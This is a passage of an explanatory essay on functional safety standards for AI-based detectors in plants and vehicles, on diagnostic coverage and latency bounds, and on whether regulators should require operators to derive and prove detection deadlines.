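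For road vehicles, ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. Simkin (2021), in a presentation on the early draft, described its scope as undesired behaviour due to functional insufficiencies, systematic faults and random hardware faults. That scope includes no time limit. However, a later ISO draft has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, and ISO 26262 already contains the fault-tolerant time interval.

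### How older time limits reach AI components

The older standards base their time limits on the hazard, so the limits apply whatever technology the safeguard uses. A neural network used as the tank's detector must meet the same 60-second deadline, even if no AI standard includes that figure.

If a network only controls the inlet and a float switch at 0.92 m protects against overflow, the time limit applies to the switch and the valve instead. TR 5469 treats the two arrangements as different usage levels. The learned detector is part of the safety system, whereas the learned controller is outside that system but can affect how often the plant needs it. Using the network only as a controller is easier to justify because nobody has to predict how the network will fail.

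*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Engineers therefore have to justify a learned detector with alternative safety arguments. In Britain, they can argue from first principles where no established standard or code of practice exists. A measured latency bound could form part of that argument, although the IET warns that following its guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

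### Where the older methods fail

Conventional safety analysis begins with a list of the ways in which a component can fail and how often each failure occurs. Engineers then calculate the diagnostic coverage:

$$\text{diagnostic coverage}=\frac{\text{rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect}}{\text{rate of all dangerous failures}}$$

Suppose a level sensor has ten dangerous failures per million hours. Six are caused by sticking, three by drift, and one by a broken cable. If the diagnostics detect sticking and broken cables but not drift, their coverage is 70%.

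Coverage is the share of all errors that a detector catches, but nobody knows the total number of errors for a neural network. Suppose a network has 100 known errors and 100 undiscovered ones, all equally frequent. A detector that catches 90 of the known errors and would catch 20 of the undiscovered ones appears to have 90% coverage, but its true coverage is 55%.

The calculation is also meant for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. A network's errors are usually systematic, because a network that misreads an image will normally misread it every time. IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults mainly through careful specification, development and testing. This is harder with a network, because its behaviour comes from data rather than a complete specification. TR 5469 suggests building a fault model, a simplified list of what can go wrong in each element. The list can be complete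 only at its chosen level of detail, so it can still leave out the input that causes an accident.

Periodic self-tests have a similar weakness. A test that sends a stored image through the lane-departure network once a second can detect a broken processor within about a second. But the network may keep recognising the stored image while it misreads the foggy road ahead, so the interval between self-tests doesn't limit how long this error goes undetected.

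The start of the time limit may be unclear. In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval begins when a fault occurs in an electrical or electronic system, but a neural network can misread a foggy scene without any such fault. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these performance insufficiencies. In such cases, engineers have to choose another starting point before they can derive a deadline.

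TR 5469 also describes a statistical approach. Engineers can't obtain a hard upper bound on an AI system's error rate, but they can calculate a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to the data in operation. TR 5469 gives the example of repeating a final on-site test of a safety stopping function to show that the relevant values stay within a set limit. The same approach works for alarm times. It doesn't require the missing list of failure modes, but engineers have to justify the assumption that the test data are similar enough to the data in operation.

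### Whether the law should require a bound

A general rule that set a single deadline would not work, because systems differ too much in how quickly they must respond. The tank's detector receives only one reading a second, so it could not meet the 200 milliseconds that BMW's switch-over allows, and the tank's 60 seconds would be too long for the car.

Fixed time limits can work for a narrow activity, where the regulator knows roughly what the equipment does and what happens if it fails. For example, ICAO's time-to-alert changes with the phase of flight, and UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. A general AI law covers too many kinds of equipment for a regulator to know this about all of them.

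The alternative is to require operators to derive a deadline for each hazard and prove that their safeguard meets it. None of the documents above proposes this for AI in general. Thapa and colleagues come closest, since they make detection-to-containment latency the first of their five assurance criteria. They also urge policymakers to define assurance evidence and procurement standards instead of relying on high-level principles alone. But they don't call for a legal time limit, and they describe their criteria as analytical requirements, not a complete compliance framework.

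The process industries could adopt such a duty without radical change, because IEC 61511 already requires engineers to specify a response time for each safety instrumented function. For AI, the law would have to divide the work between suppliers and operators. A supplier who sells the same detector to a hundred plants can't know each plant's deadline, but can report alarm times and false-alarm rates for a stated fault class. Each operator would then derive the deadline for its own plant and check that the supplier's results apply there.

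The cost of testing is a serious objection. Showing that at most one alarm in 1,000 is late takes about 3,000 trials, and an update may require new trials. A small waterworks might put off a security update to avoid the expense of retesting. Regulators could reduce the burden by matching the required probability to the possible harm, and by accepting simpler protection. For example, a tank shouldn't need a latency test if its overflow pipe can carry the greatest possible inflow.

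Operators might also make up figures if a law required a maximum detection time for every fault, because no detector can guarantee an alarm for a stealthy attack. It would be better to let operators show that an undetected attack can't cause serious damage.

The fault class would be the easiest part to manipulate. A supplier could meet almost any deadline by leaving slow drifts and rare weather out of it, and the report would look complete to someone who didn't know the plant. Regulators would need engineers who could spot the omission. These engineers may be scarce, since Thapa and colleagues find that even infrastructure operators' security teams often lack the AI skills they need.

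Despite these problems, a duty to derive and prove a deadline is better than a universal deadline or no requirement. It makes sense to start with plants where a late alarm could kill people and no simpler device can prevent the harm. Operators of those plants already depend on the detector being fast enough, so a regulator can reasonably ask for evidence that it is.
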